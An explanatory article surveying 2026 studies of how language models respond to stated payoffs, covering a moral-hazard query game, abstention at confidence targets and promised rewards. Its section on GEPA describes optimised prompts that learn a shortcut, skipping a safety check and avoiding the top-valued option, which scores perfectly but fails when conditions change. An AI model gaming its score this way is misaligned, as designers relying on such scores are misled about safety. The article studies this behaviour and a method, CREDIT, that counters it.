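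### Paying to learn what another agent needs to know

Malenfant (2026) tested whether finished models respond to stated payoffs in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using a text game based on Bengt Holmström's 1982 theory of teams. In that theory, each member bears the full cost of their own effort but gets only a share of what it adds.

Two agents each choose among four options with visible values. One of each agent's options is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Before choosing, an agent can either answer a simple question of its own for 0.35 points or skip it and spend points to query the other agent's case. The findings of this check are useful only to the other agent, and the agent that made the query can post a warning. An agent earns 0.15 for picking its best safe option, and each earns another 0.50 if both do so.

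To isolate the private incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded only if the tested model made the query. The team reward was 1 in total, and Malenfant varied the model's share of it, α, and the query's cost, k. For the model itself, querying pays if

α > 0.35 + k.

With k = 0.10 and α = 0.40, the model earns 0.45 if it queries and 0.50 if it doesn't, although the query adds more than 0.5 to the two agents' total. Malenfant told the model to maximise its own payoff and showed it both payoffs, so it only had to pick the larger number to follow the incentive.

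Each of five models made 3,015 decisions. "Just below" and "just above" in the table mean a share 0.05 away from the boundary:

| Model | Mean error in the boundary | Queries just below | Queries at the boundary | Queries just above | Queries in all cases where it loses by querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
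| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | none found | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like payoff maximisers, and their small errors come mainly from how they handled exact ties. Opus's small error is more misleading because, although Opus switched sharply at the boundary, it queried in nearly half of the cases where querying was a loss. It did so more often when the loss was larger than 0.05.

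Fable queried almost every time, although it correctly identified the larger payoff whenever it was asked. In its written reasons, it typically acknowledged the private loss and prioritized protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice. In one case it refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". These reasons fit its choices but do not establish what caused them.

A designer therefore can't assume that a model will maximise a payoff just because it understands how the payoff works. A designer who wrote a contract on that assumption would have predicted Sol's behaviour but been badly wrong about Fable's. In this game, being wrong about Fable works in the designer's favour, because Fable supplied a check that the stated payoff discouraged, while Sol withheld one that the team needed.

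The models also behaved differently in the full game, where two copies of the same model played together. Fable queried 26.7% of the time at a cost of 0.10 and less than 6% at 0.15 or above, and its teams never succeeded. Sol became more cooperative. It still queried 70–80% of the time at costs from 0.20 to 0.30, even though an agent that expects its partner to query gains by not querying once the cost exceeds 0.15. At costs from 0.20 to 0.30, each agent does at least as well when both query as when neither does.

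OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have since succeeded three of the five models, and they may respond differently.

### Instructions that made the check unnecessary

Malenfant also used a prompt optimiser called GEPA, in which the model reviews records of its own attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions while its weights stay the same. With the new instructions, Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

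All three of Muse's optimised prompts contained the same shortcut, which was to avoid the option with the highest visible value and take the next one. This worked because the top option in the standard game was always the unsafe one. Malenfant didn't tell the agents this, but they could infer it from scores over many episodes. Skipping the query also led to a higher score. Two agents that query and then choose correctly score 0.55 each, while two that skip the query, answer their own questions and still choose correctly score 1.

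Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed which option was unsafe. The table gives Muse's team success, including its results with CREDIT, Malenfant's alternative method:

| Unsafe option | Original prompt | GEPA | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest in value | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated to value | 89.1% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Always the lowest in value | 100% | 0% | 100% |

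In the last row, the top option is safe and correct, but the GEPA prompts still steered Muse away from it. Opus also reached 100% team success in the original game with each of its three GEPA prompts, so that score could not distinguish them. With one prompt, Opus queried every time and kept succeeding after the change. With the other two, it used the shortcut and failed after the change, as Muse did.

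CREDIT makes the shortcut useless during optimisation. For each visible case, it creates four versions that look identical but differ in which options are unsafe, so no rule based on the visible text can solve them all. It then replays each episode with and without the query and calculates

value of the query = score with the query − best score without it.

The query's credit is its smallest value across the four versions, or zero if that value is negative or the agent failed to query in any version. CREDIT also optimises the instructions in stages. The agent first practises deciding when to query, then passing on the warning, then using it, and finally all three together.

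With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried every time and succeeded in every version of the game. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B made 99% of the possible queries in the original game, but its teams succeeded only 42.2% of the time because they often failed to pass on or use the information.

The credit for a query's value may not explain much of this. If one agent stops querying, its uninformed partner can still guess correctly, and the average score rises from 0.55 to 0.775. The query's smallest value is therefore −0.225, so its credit is zero. All three Opus runs passed the final stage with zero credit. They qualified by querying, passing on the warning and using it, so those requirements probably mattered more.

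CREDIT can also produce checks that serve no purpose. When the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, Opus still paid for every query, although none improved the result. The designer must also be able to construct the hidden versions, much as training in *EchoSpec* required knowing which documents held the answer.

### Confidence targets that models ignore

Kalai and colleagues argue that confidence targets should be stated in the prompt, because without one no single model can be best at every trade-off between answering and abstaining. In their later case study, four frontier models abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

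Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models that abstain are actually applying the target. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. The prompts used the 0-to-1 version of the scheme, in which abstaining at a target of 0.9 earns 0.9. In half the tests, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average shares of questions on which the models abstained were:

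| Stated target | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, but raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly reduced abstention in both columns. A model with stable beliefs should never decline a question at one target and answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, the models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%.

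The models might have failed because they didn't know their own chances of being right. So Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, the models scored 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often they abstained by less than four percentage points.

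Moon did not test frontier models, which may do better. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the target rose but were still far from following it. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions when it should have answered any question it had at least a 10% chance of getting right. *I-CALM* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt. According to Moon, it found that whether the model answered depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

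The small models in these tests also had a harder task than the models in Malenfant's game, which were given both payoffs already calculated. Time to reason may matter too. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had models play matching pennies, a game where one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. When Qwen3.8 had to answer immediately, changing one player's prize had little detectable effect on its choices. When Gemma 4 could reason first and the prize was large, it usually made the same choice in all 40 replies to a prompt.

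Training on stated targets has had mixed results. The method from He and colleagues, which kept the full penalties early in training, made a model abstain more at higher targets. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with the target in the prompt but found no consistent gain from making the reward depend on that target. Their runs were short, at 252 updates each.

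Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at a target of 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a target it wasn't trained on. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%.

A developer can instead apply the target outside the model, by releasing an answer only when an estimate of its chance of being right is high enough. Terven and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-14B to make this estimate. Filtering with it released answers to 30.9% of one set of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Filtering with the original model's own calibrated confidence released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. But on another set, the trained filter scored worse than always abstaining. An outside filter also gives the answering model no incentive to look for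 more evidence.

### Promised rewards and real resources

Offering a model an outcome it appears to prefer doesn't seem to help either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough for a fitted ranking to predict 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

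Judges preferred the entry written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, they preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore do better work, but a favoured outcome didn't lead them to do it. Entries written for harmful outcomes did worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no outcome attached.

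*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. When promised money, the model reported higher motivation before a task (85.0, up from 81.0), but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sets out three requirements for a real incentive:

- The principal can set it, and the agent can observe it before acting.
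- It depends on verified results, not on the agent's own claims.
- It changes what the agent can do or what it receives.

A promise of a bonus in a prompt fails these tests if the promise has no consequences. A contract with a company that sells a model's work can pass them, since the company receives real money. Su also proves that an agent maximising its payoff will act the same under two schemes that give it the same options and payoffs. Su calls this result trivial but useful as a diagnostic. A model may still respond to text, because text can change what it believes or which goal it pursues. Sol followed the payoffs in Malenfant's game although it received nothing, which suggests that it treated them as an instruction.

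Su compared promised payoffs with real resources in 240 runs on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings. When warned that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success," the model completed 52 tasks instead of 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another condition, Su gave valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and allowed one retry on any task that failed a check. All 60 tasks succeeded, at 4.8 times the cost.

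This comparison is weaker evidence about incentives than it appears. Scores on three of the four task types were already perfect or nearly so, so even a helpful promise could barely have raised them. And a stronger model with a second attempt should do better even if it ignores incentives.

A closer test would make an agent's future resources depend on its verified record. For example, a developer could let the coding agent publish changes without review only while audits of its earlier reports found no false claims. Su's simulation includes such a scheme, but it assumes that the agent values its future resources. The experiment with real models included no such record, so it could not test whether they value future resources.
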